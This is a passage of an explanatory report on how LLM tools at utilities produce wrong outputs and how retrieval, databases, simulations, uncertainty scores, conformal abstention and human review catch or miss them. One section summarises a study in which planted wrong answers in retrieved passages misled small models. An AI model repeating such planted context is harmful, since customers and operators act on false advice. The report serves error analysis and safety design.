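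One employee who misunderstood the rule could mislead only the customers they spoke to. Suppose the chatbot handles 2,000 questions a month about such bills and gets 10% of them wrong. If the average overpayment is also £520 and every misled customer pays, the supplier collects £104,000 a month that it is not owed. After six months, it owes refunds to 1,200 people. To find them, it needs the saved conversations and each customer's billing record. If it kept only the number of chats and an average satisfaction score, it may be unable to identify them. The score may even have been high, since the answers were quick and clear.

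Debt advice can do harm by leaving something out. Suppose a customer owes £600 and asks when it is due. The chatbot correctly gives the date, 14 days away, but does not mention that the licence requires the supplier to offer an affordable repayment plan. The customer could have paid £25 a month for two years. Instead, they borrow the money and repay £780, £180 more than they owed.

Wrong advice about disconnection can be dangerous whether it overstates or understates the risk. Suppose a supplier is not allowed to disconnect a household with a young child in winter. If a chatbot wrongly tells such a family that it faces disconnection, the parents may pay the bill with their rent money or leave the heating off to save. If it wrongly tells an unprotected household that its supply cannot be cut off, the residents may ignore the warning letters until an engineer arrives. A refund would correct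 most billing errors, but it would not undo the effects of several nights without heating, or of a power cut on a home dialysis patient whom the chatbot had wrongly turned away from priority help.

A supplier that gives wrong advice can face regulatory action for breaching its licence and, separately, compensation claims from customers. Energy suppliers in Great Britain cannot defend a breach by blaming the AI. A regulator would probably look at the whole pattern, including how many customers received the advice and how soon the supplier corrected it. In many legal systems, a customer seeking compensation would have to show that the supplier gave the advice carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that it cost them money. The customer who paid £520 too much can prove the loss with a bank statement, but someone who sat in a cold house because of a wrong answer would find the harm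 much harder to put a figure on.

A warning on the chatbot would not cancel the supplier's licence duties, however a court treated it. The warning could make reliance on the chatbot look less reasonable, especially if it appeared beside the answer and gave a telephone number. But the supplier provided the chatbot to answer such questions, and a general warning under every answer doesn't show which few are wrong. The supplier might also point to the correct rule on another page of its website, but a customer who doesn't know the rule cannot tell which of the two pages is right.

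## Which technical measures prevent or catch wrong outputs?

Retrieval, databases and simulations prevent many errors by supplying facts the model lacks. Automatic checks then catch some of the remaining errors. They work best when the model's answers vary or depart from their source, but they often miss an error that a tool repeats every time, such as a limit from an outdated procedure.

### How retrieval fails at each stage

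Retrieval can lose or distort a fact at every stage. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 types of error, found by running thousands of questions through a system built to resemble those in commercial use.

Some errors begin when the software splits documents into passages. Suppose a manual names a pump in one paragraph and gives its pressure limit in the next. If the split falls between them, the passage with the limit doesn't name the pump, and a search for that pump may miss the limit. Leung and colleagues saw this with a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The passage with the reason referred only to "the country", so the search rated it irrelevant.

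The search can also find only half of the information a question needs. For one question about the finances of two companies, all the top passages were about the same company. Many systems then use another model to rank the passages and pass on only the best. When one tool was asked which of two defendants got the longer sentence, the search found passages about both, but the ranking step dropped the one about the eight-year sentence, and the tool wrongly named the defendant who got four years.

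The model may answer wrongly even when it has relevant passages. One question was about how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered that year but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. A maintenance tool could likewise report "no defects found" when an inspection report is missing.

Leung and colleagues suggest remedies for each stage, including splitting documents at their headings, letting passages overlap, combining keyword search with search by meaning, and filtering documents by labels. For a utility, the most useful label may be whether a document is still in force, because the system can then exclude old procedures before it searches. Their 16 types leave out faults in the documents themselves, so a system could avoid all 16 and still quote an outdated rule.

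Retrieving more passages does not reliably prevent wrong answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not always improve answers, possibly because the model must find the right evidence in more text. This is consistent with EPRI's benchmark, in which web search added only a few points. The paper also distinguishes failures to find the evidence, to fit it into the prompt, and to use it. Each needs a different fix, but a single accuracy score doesn't show which one occurred.

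### The Stanford test of legal tools

The best-known test of commercial retrieval tools comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale (2025) put 202 legal questions to three research tools between March and May 2024. Suppliers had strongly promoted such tools, claiming among other things that their citations were "hallucination-free". The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement.

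Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so on just over one in six. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, but Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 19% accurately because it gave incomplete answers or none to 62%. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, so its overall hallucination rate was low mostly because it gave so few complete answers.

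Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but 20% of those from Westlaw, where 61% involved a reasoning error. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any that pointed to overruled cases. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad law also removed the reader's best clue that a statement was wrong.

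These results come from deliberately hard questions and are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that both suppliers have since released newer products. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its own tests had found a lower rate, but it did not publish them.

At least one of the newer products has also been involved in errors. In April 2026, a US appeal court criticised a lawyer whose staff had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to prepare a brief that cited real authorities but contained false quotations. Ordinary software could catch such errors by searching the cited document for the exact words in quotation marks, but this search would not show whether a genuine quotation supports the argument.

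### Retrieval tests from 2026

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of search method and model on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The best combination, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code. The worst result was 48%, for the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B on data protection.

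About 1.5% of GPT-5's claims on data protection lacked support, but the average answer contained 18 claims, so one answer in five had at least one unsupported claim.

The best search method varied by model. On data protection questions, switching GPT-5 from keyword search to search by meaning raised its share of faulty answers from 20% to 36%. On civil code questions, the same switch lowered Llama's share from 46% to 32%. A utility therefore needs to test the combination of model and search method it plans to use.

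Das and colleagues also report stricter rates that count only claims the evidence contradicts. These rates may be unreliable, because four of the eight systems have a higher strict rate than ordinary rate on the civil code. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, since the ordinary rate includes contradicted claims.

Evidence is mixed on how well language models handle questions with false premises. On a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates when a question contained a false assumption. But the three legal tools in the Stanford test were most accurate on such questions. The studies used different tools and questions, so a utility can't assume that its own tool will correct a planner who asks about a transformer that doesn't exist.

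Better search mattered more than the choice of LLM in another test. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) paired GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three search models and asked 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. With the best search model, 94% of answers were correct on average, compared with 76.5% for the next best. Switching between the two LLMs changed the average by less than two percentage points. The retrieved passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best search model and 82% with the weakest.

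Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the winning search model. They wrote the questions to share few words with the relevant passages, which may favour a model that is good at matching meanings. They also used GPT-5.2 to grade all the answers, including its own, and report that an internal review found the grading 99% accurate.

Butler and Butler's figures also show that a correct answer doesn't prove that retrieval worked. With the weakest search model, Gemini received the intended passage for only 53% of the questions but answered 75% correctly. Another passage may have contained the answer, or Gemini may have produced it from its training. Butler and Butler count a correct answer as a hallucination if the passages don't support it, because a reader can't verify it from them. This rule is sensible for a regulated company, which may later have to show what it based a decision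 on.

A retrieved passage can also make an answer worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models passages that contained a planted wrong answer. Of their 2,350 replies, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right. Given the correct passage, the same models answered 53% to 73% of questions correctly. Larger models may be misled less often, but an outdated company procedure would be harder to reject than a planted error because it is a genuine document and was once correct.

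### Keeping the facts outside the model

A utility can also limit the LLM to identifying what a question is about or turning it into a database query, and have ordinary software supply the answer. For the invented customer with the £1,300 energy bill, the LLM only has to recognise that the question concerns an old bill. A program then applies the 12-month limit and will calculate 12 × £65 = £780 every time. The program should take the dates from the billing system, because the LLM could misread a phrase like "since the spring before last" in the customer's message.

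EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents aLLarMa, a grid-alarm tool that anyone can try online. A user asks a question in plain English and receives a network diagram, a table of results and an explanation written by an LLM. EPRI says the tool keeps operational data separate from the LLM and that "by-design guardrails eliminate hallucinations". The slides give no test results to support this claim.

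If the table comes straight from the database, this separation should prevent one serious kind of error, because the LLM can't add an alarm that never happened. But the LLM can still write the wrong query. In the storm case, a relay tripped Line 12 because of a fallen wire. Suppose the operator asks such a tool, "Which lines have tripped on a fault since 02:00?" The LLM writes a query for alarms labelled "line fault", but this utility's relays use the label "protection operated". The query returns nothing, so the LLM tells the operator that no line has tripped on a fault, which is a hallucination even though every record in the database is correct.

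The LLM can also misdescribe a correct result, for instance by repeating the storm summary's mistake about Line 12 beneath a table that lists the breaker correctly. Suppose the LLM writes the right query 97% of the time and then explains 98% of the results correctly. The share of questions that pass both steps is

0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951

so about 49 questions in 1,000 would go wrong even if the database had no errors.

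Designers can make these errors easier to see by having the tool show its query in plain words and report how many records it searched. A result of "400 alarms since 02:00, none labelled 'line fault'" would give the operator more reason for doubt than "no faults". For the most important questions, engineers can write and test a fixed set of queries in advance and let the LLM choose only among them. This would prevent the LLM from making up a label, though it could still choose the wrong query.

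EPRI has recently added "basic suggested actions" to aLLarMa. A list of alarms doesn't include the right responses, so keeping the data separate can't guarantee good advice. EPRI's claim may hold for invented records in the table, but it is too strong for the tool's answers as a whole.

The same slides describe Raphson, an EPRI assistant for grid studies. It drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, sets up the simulations, and writes up the results. It also fixes basic problems in the model or simulation, which could save a lot of time. But if a fix changed a line's rating, the simulation could run correctly and still give results for a grid that doesn't match the real one. The engineer therefore needs to see every change to the model as well as the final report.

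### Testing advice on a simulated grid

A simulation can check an LLM's advice as well as supply it with facts. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an 11-step process built around a digital twin, a computer model that represents the current state of the grid. The LLM drafts suggestions from the operator's question and live measurements. The digital twin simulates these suggestions before the operator sees them, and only the workable ones go forward. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and run the simulation again. The software removes any option that could cause a major disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest.

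In this design, the simulation calculates currents and voltages from physical laws, so it can show that a plan would overload a line even when the LLM's explanation is persuasive. But it tests only the options that the LLM drafted. If the LLM leaves out the best one, the operator chooses among worse ones. A plan can also be electrically sound and still break a safety rule, for instance by energising a line that a crew is about to work on.

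Choi and colleagues did not report a test of this process on operators' decisions. Their preliminary experiment instead matched equipment names, which often differ between a utility's live model and its planning model. A small open model, Mistral 7B, matched them within a minute, while staff usually need weeks. For one event on the grid, the converted model gave results very similar to those of the live one. That is encouraging, but a test on a single event could easily miss a wrong match on a lightly loaded line. If a utility used such matches to build its digital twin, a wrong match could end up in the simulation that is supposed to catch LLM errors.

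A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), lists validating grid models and certifying AI among the remaining challenges. The laboratory, now called NLR, has since moved on to AI agents that set up and run grid studies. NLR's *Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, updated in September 2026, leaves experts responsible for reviewing the assumptions and validating the outputs.

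NLR is also developing surrogate models, which learn from past simulations to estimate the result of a new one much faster. NLR still uses full simulations and human review as part of validation. These steps matter because a utility in a hurry might check an LLM's advice with a surrogate alone. Like the LLM's advice, the surrogate's result would be a statistical estimate, and it would probably be least reliable in conditions unlike those in the past simulations.

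### Asking the same question several times

For the many questions that no database or simulation can settle, software can look for signs of uncertainty in the model's own answers. Das and colleagues mention SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that compares several outputs from the same model. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard based on the same principle, which abstained when two answers disagreed.

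Semantic entropy turns the amount of disagreement into a number. The software asks the question perhaps ten times, with random sampling switched on. It then puts answers with the same meaning into one group, so that "every year" and "every 12 months" count as one answer. A second model can do this by testing whether each answer implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

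where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose five of ten answers say that a valve needs testing every year, three say every six months and two say every two years. H is then about 1.49. If all ten agree, H is zero. The tool abstains when H is above a limit that the company has chosen.

Measuring semantic entropy works well when a model is guessing, because its guesses tend to vary, but it misses a mistake the model makes every time. The invented water company's tool gave the old notice period of "five days" in all ten runs because its library held an outdated rule. The semantic entropy was therefore zero, as it would be for a correct answer.

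If the second model groups "ten days" with "ten working days", the software will miss a disagreement that matters to customers. A question can also have high entropy simply because it has several good answers. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, which may be acceptable for a licence question but not for every chatbot message.

### Checking each claim against its source

Claim-checking software splits an answer into small factual statements, compares each with the source, and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither. The tool can then remove the unsupported statements or send the whole answer to a person. Das and colleagues used this method to measure the error rates in their study.

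Splitting an answer into claims for checking can lose a condition. RefChecker, a method described by Das and colleagues, reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object. For example, one rule is that a relay should cover 75% of a line where a second circuit runs alongside. A checker might reduce this to "relay, covers, 75% of line", which omits the second circuit and would be wrong for most lines.

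Claim checking also misses omissions, and it can't catch an outdated rule by comparing it with the same outdated document. Catching an outdated rule requires separate evidence, such as a register of procedures currently in force.

Many of these checks rely on a second model, which also makes errors. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether retrieved text contained enough information to answer a question. The model agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 cases. Under their definition, text can be "sufficient" even if the answer in it is wrong, so an outdated procedure would pass the check.

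Most of the warnings from a checker that is 93% accurate could still be false alarms. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a checker judges both right and wrong answers with 93% accuracy. It flags about 47 of the wrong answers and about 67 of the 950 right ones. Staff who review the flagged answers find that nearly 60% were right, and may start to skip the check.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the tool's, but two copies of one model may misread a footnote in the same way. Using another developer's model as the checker may help, but not if both models receive the same wrong document. Magesh and colleagues chose not to have legal tools check themselves and graded every answer by hand. Hand grading is practical for a study of 202 questions but not for a tool that answers thousands a week.

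### Answering only some of the questions

All these methods signal doubt, but the tool then has to act on that signal, which models do badly on their own. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. Even the best models chose it less than 40% of the time. A gate outside the model may be more dependable than an instruction in the prompt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes one that blocks an answer whenever a score passes a set limit, whatever the model has written.

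Suppose a utility tests its tool on 1,000 questions and sorts the answers by confidence score. The tool gets 800 right. The utility can now choose how many questions the tool should answer.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Questions sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% | 200 |
| 600 | 576 | 24 | 96% | 400 |
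| 300 | 297 | 3 | 99% | 700 |

If the tool answers only the 600 questions it is surest of out of 1,000, wrong answers fall from 200 to 24. Most of this reduction comes from using the confidence score to choose the questions, since 600 picked at random would include about 120 wrong answers. Staff must then answer the other 400, which takes 40 hours at six minutes each, even though the tool would have got 224 of them right. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 176 avoided errors would have done.

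The 24 remaining errors have high confidence scores. They may include most of the errors caused by outdated rules and misread tables, because the tool repeats those answers consistently. If the company raises the cut-off, it may lose hundreds of good answers before it removes these errors.

Real gains have been smaller than in this example. Joren and colleagues combined a confidence score with their judgement of whether the text was sufficient, and raised the share of the models' answers that were correct by 2–10%. They warn against relying on sufficiency alone, because leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient.

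Conformal prediction can set the cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, it gives a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, suppose a company uses a tool to sort fault reports into eight types. The company takes 99 past reports whose type it knows and gives each a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right type. It sets the limit at the 90th-lowest score. For a new report, the tool lists every type whose score is at or below that limit.

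The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new report and the other 99 were equally likely to arrive in any order. When the 100 scores are ranked, the score of the new report's right type is then equally likely to fall in any place. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit, in which case the right type is on the list.

The 90% applies to all the lists together. Suppose 600 of 1,000 lists contain only one type, and the company acts on those without a check. About 100 of the 1,000 will miss the right type. If all 100 are among the 600, one in six of the unchecked reports is wrong.

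Conformal abstention, which Leung and colleagues suggest for tools that answer when they shouldn't, can limit wrong answers directly. In one version, the company chooses the highest acceptable probability, α, that the next question will get a wrong answer. It tests the tool on n questions and lowers the cut-off as far as possible while

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the tool getting the next question wrong. With 1,000 test questions and α = 2.5%, the tool may give up to 24 wrong answers, because 25/1,001 is just under 2.5% and 26/1,001 is above it. In the example, this limit sets the cut-off at 600 answers.

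The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, but the tool is then much less helpful. With a random score, the tool would reach 24 wrong answers after about 120 questions and send the other 880 to staff. The 2.5% is a share of all questions asked, including those sent to staff. Among the answers users see, 4% are wrong, and most of those could be about gas safety.

Exchangeability is hard to maintain at a utility because questions during a storm differ from those in the test, and rules change. Suppose the company revises a procedure and forgets to update the tool's library, which makes 30 of the 576 right answers wrong. The tool's confidence scores for those answers don't change, so it still gives them, and its wrong answers rise to 54 per 1,000 questions, more than twice the limit. If the company repeats its test with the old answer key, it will still count only 24 wrong answers.

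## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors but accept many others, and wrong advice can make them abandon a correct answer. Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial, doctors whose LLM advice included planted errors put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose advice had none.

### Why checking is harder than it looks

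Researchers studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before LLMs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis in which Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the bias to people giving less of their limited attention to a machine that usually works. LLMs make this worse because their fluent explanations add credibility. A colleague who is unsure of a valve number may write a question mark beside it, but an LLM can state a wrong number as fluently as a correct one.

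Some checks, such as looking for an alarm that a summary left out, take as long as the original job. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to find a rule in the company's procedures. If she spends one minute reading a tool's answer and five minutes confirming it there, the tool has slowed her down. A link to the right paragraph might cut the check to two minutes, but she could then miss an exception on another page. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers may therefore do less checking on the outputs that need it most.

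Errors also become rarer as tools improve. A reviewer who reads 40 outputs a day sees two errors a day if 5% are wrong, but only one a week if 0.5% are wrong. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people relied too much on an AI's recommendations, and more so the longer they used it. It suggests that people disengage when an AI recommends a complete decision, because they have too little left to do. On hard questions, they may not understand the problem well enough to disagree.

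### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning in each case. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

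These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, it must have put the right diagnosis first only about 62% of the time on the three with flawed advice. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, so the trial shows that such training does not remove automation bias. It can't show whether training reduces the bias, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it can be, reporting that 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnosis task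 did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than at baseline.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were simulated and came without an LLM's explanations, so the experiment measures deference to a supposed AI rather than to fluent text.

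*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these errors. When the AI gave written reasoning but did not highlight the relevant text, tutors and the public no longer differed significantly. Experts' advantage may therefore shrink when the AI explains its wrong answer.

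The Pakistani trial resembles utility work in some ways, since doctors with serious decisions to make could choose whether to consult a real LLM. But they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about twice as long as the invented storm operator had between the alarm summary and the command. They also had more chances to become suspicious, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, a far higher rate than most companies would tolerate. A utility engineer has a different advantage, because a current procedure or a relay record can often settle a question that a written medical case leaves open.

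Benefits caseworkers are a closer counterpart to call handlers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which concerns US food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which LLM chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. This finding does not show how often caseworkers accept inaccurate answers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which is closer to plant work, compares an LLM chat with a conventional dashboard in industrial tasks, including how willing participants said they would be to rely on each. Stated willingness is a weak guide to behaviour, because an operator who promises to double-check may not do so during a storm at night.

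*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers a design that a utility could copy for its own test. Thirty-five clinicians worked through 12 medical emergencies: three without AI, three with information that a simulated AI had assembled, and six with information and a recommendation. The simulated system was 75% accurate. A control room could run a similar comparison with recordings of past storms to see whether operators do better with a list of relevant alarms than with advice on which breaker to close.

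### How many errors get through?

The number of errors that pass review is

errors passed = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

In the earlier example, a tool got 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and staff accepted 20 of those, so they caught 60% of the errors. The table starts from this case and then assumes that the company buys a better model.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that pass |
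|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 25 | 60% | 10 |
| 25 | 20% | 20 |
| 25 | 4% | 24 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

Halving the model's errors brings no benefit if reviewers become less attentive and catch only 20% of them, and the company is worse off if the catch rate falls further. A much better model that makes only 10 errors is safer even with no review at all.

The catch rate can also fall when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose that 30 of the original 50 errors are obvious and reviewers catch 27 of them, while the other 20 are subtle and they catch 3. The new model removes 25 obvious errors and no subtle ones. Reviewers with the same skill now catch only 7 or 8 of the remaining 25. The model makes half as many errors, but the number reviewers miss falls only from 20 to 17 or 18, or by about an eighth.

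Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 19 errors to the 20 they missed, for a total of 39, which is still fewer than the 50 the company would have had without review. With the better model and the same reviewers, 10 errors pass and the reviewers add 19 or 20. The company ends up with about 30 errors, more than the 25 it would have had without review.

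Medical Economics reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task than the AI, but made results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better. Those experiments cover many kinds of AI and task, so they don't show that a utility should drop review. A tool may be better than staff at most questions but worse at the few where a mistake could injure someone, and review is more likely to help if the company directs it at those questions.

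### The nuclear regulator's paper

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy within NCC Group, to write a paper on how AI differs from conventional software. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise and diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge. It warns that putting a human in the loop is not necessarily enough, because supervision works only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the plant to a safe state. Adelard compares the operator to a safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to notice dangerous driving in time to stop the car.

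In the storm case, the second condition is easy to meet, because leaving Line 12's breaker open keeps the broken line dead. The first is much harder, because the summary gives the operator no reason to suspect that Line 12 differs from the other 30 lines. Adelard notes that some faults, such as a wrong but highly plausible output, have no visible symptoms.

Adelard also warns that organisations often add a human as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for faults they could not easily have found. If a company has an operator approve 200 LLM summaries a shift, it can blame the operator for a missed alarm even though the approval step may have done little to prevent it.

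The paper separates error handling into stages, beginning with a suspicion that "something may be wrong". Operators should feel able to raise a suspicion even if an investigation finds no fault. To investigate, they need logs, a way to trace an output to its data, and a way to return to a trusted state. They must also be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but says it may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data, both of which utilities face during a storm.

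These are expert judgements, not experimental results, and Adelard recommends more research into what operators need in order to detect AI errors.

Adelard also suggests reversing the roles. The operator decides first, the AI raises an alert if its answer differs, and the operator makes the final decision. A missed alert then leaves the company no worse off than it was without the AI, as long as the operator has not come to depend on the alerts. Adelard warns that this dependence could erode operators' skills. Adelard also expects the AI to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, which is not true of an LLM that chooses tokens partly at random. Such an LLM might raise an alert about a switching plan on one run and not on the next.

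### Deciding first, and seeing the sources

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, and others help them judge how reliable the AI is.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output belongs to the first group. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Koshy, Olson and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that tested both orders, with either the AI or the clinician giving an opinion first. The AI also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions that pointed out where they disagreed. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but the collaboration showed no clear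 advantage over the AI alone. Deciding first also removes most of the time the AI saves, so a utility might reserve it for decisions such as re-energising a line.

Reviewers who answer a question before seeing the model's answer may still abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

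The sources seem to have helped in some cases and harmed in others. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the LLM was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly vary the sources, so a doctor already persuaded by the LLM's answer may have read the sources more generously.

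The result still matters for any utility that relies on citations as a safeguard. At the hypothetical water-treatment works, an operator who correctly remembers the new chlorine limit may defer to the tool when it shows her the 2021 procedure. The tool should therefore show, next to the passage, when the document was issued and whether it is still in force.

### Warnings and confidence ratings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings specific to each answer in a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

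The rating was an average from three LLMs of different families, so it gave the doctors information about which advice was wrong as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them accept its correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones, though they still tended to follow some wrong ones. Explanations are less dependable. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

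### Planted errors and second reviewers

A company usually knows how many errors its reviewers caught but not how many they missed. It can estimate their catch rate by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 false outputs to a month's work and reviewers find 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If it plants 100 errors and reviewers find 60, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find in months when the tool makes few mistakes.

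The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If most are absurd figures, reviewers will find nearly all of them and the company will overestimate how well reviewers catch omissions and outdated limits. The software must also reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has finished with the item containing it, before anyone can act on the error. For switching plans, it would be safer to plant errors only in training exercises.

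A second reviewer helps most if the two don't miss the same errors. If each independently catches 60% of 50 errors, the number that both miss is

50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8

Suppose two reviewers check a document with 50 errors, of which 30 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each obvious error and a 15% chance of catching each subtle one. Each catches 60% of the errors on average, but together they miss about 15, because both tend to miss the subtle ones.

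Comparing the two reviewers' lists can make the review look more thorough than it is. A standard estimate of the total number of errors multiplies the number each reviewer found and divides by the number both found. Here each finds 30 and about 25 appear on both lists, which gives 30 × 30/25 = 36. Together the reviewers have found 35 different errors, so the company would conclude that one was left when there were 15.

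Two reviewers may also check less carefully if each relies on the other. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, lists this diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict and preferably start from different material. One reviewer could check the tool's answer against the cited passage while the other looks up the current procedure without seeing the answer.

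### When review works

Expert review can work well even when errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without suggestions from an image model. The displayed suggestion was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%). Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. This does not prove that pathologists caught the other errors, but the result is much better than in the mammogram experiment. The model was not an LLM, and it gave no persuasive written argument for its suggestions. The pathologists could also examine the sample itself, much as an engineer can check a tool's reading of a drawing against the drawing.

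*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some reassurance from ordinary clinical work. An LLM prepared reports for some specialists before they saw their patients, and a classifier could hardly tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the reports. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors had not directly adopted the LLM's content. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it would also appear if doctors had ignored the reports, and it does not show how many of the LLM's errors they caught.

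Time and expertise are of little use to a reviewer who can't refuse an output. Suppose a planner can approve a repair plan with one click but has to write half a page to reject it, and her manager counts the plans she completes each day. She will probably approve plans that she would have questioned if both choices had taken the same effort. A company can check its own records for this. If about 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong and a reviewer has approved 400 in a row without a change, she has probably let about 20 errors through.

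## How do public bodies test these tools before and during use?

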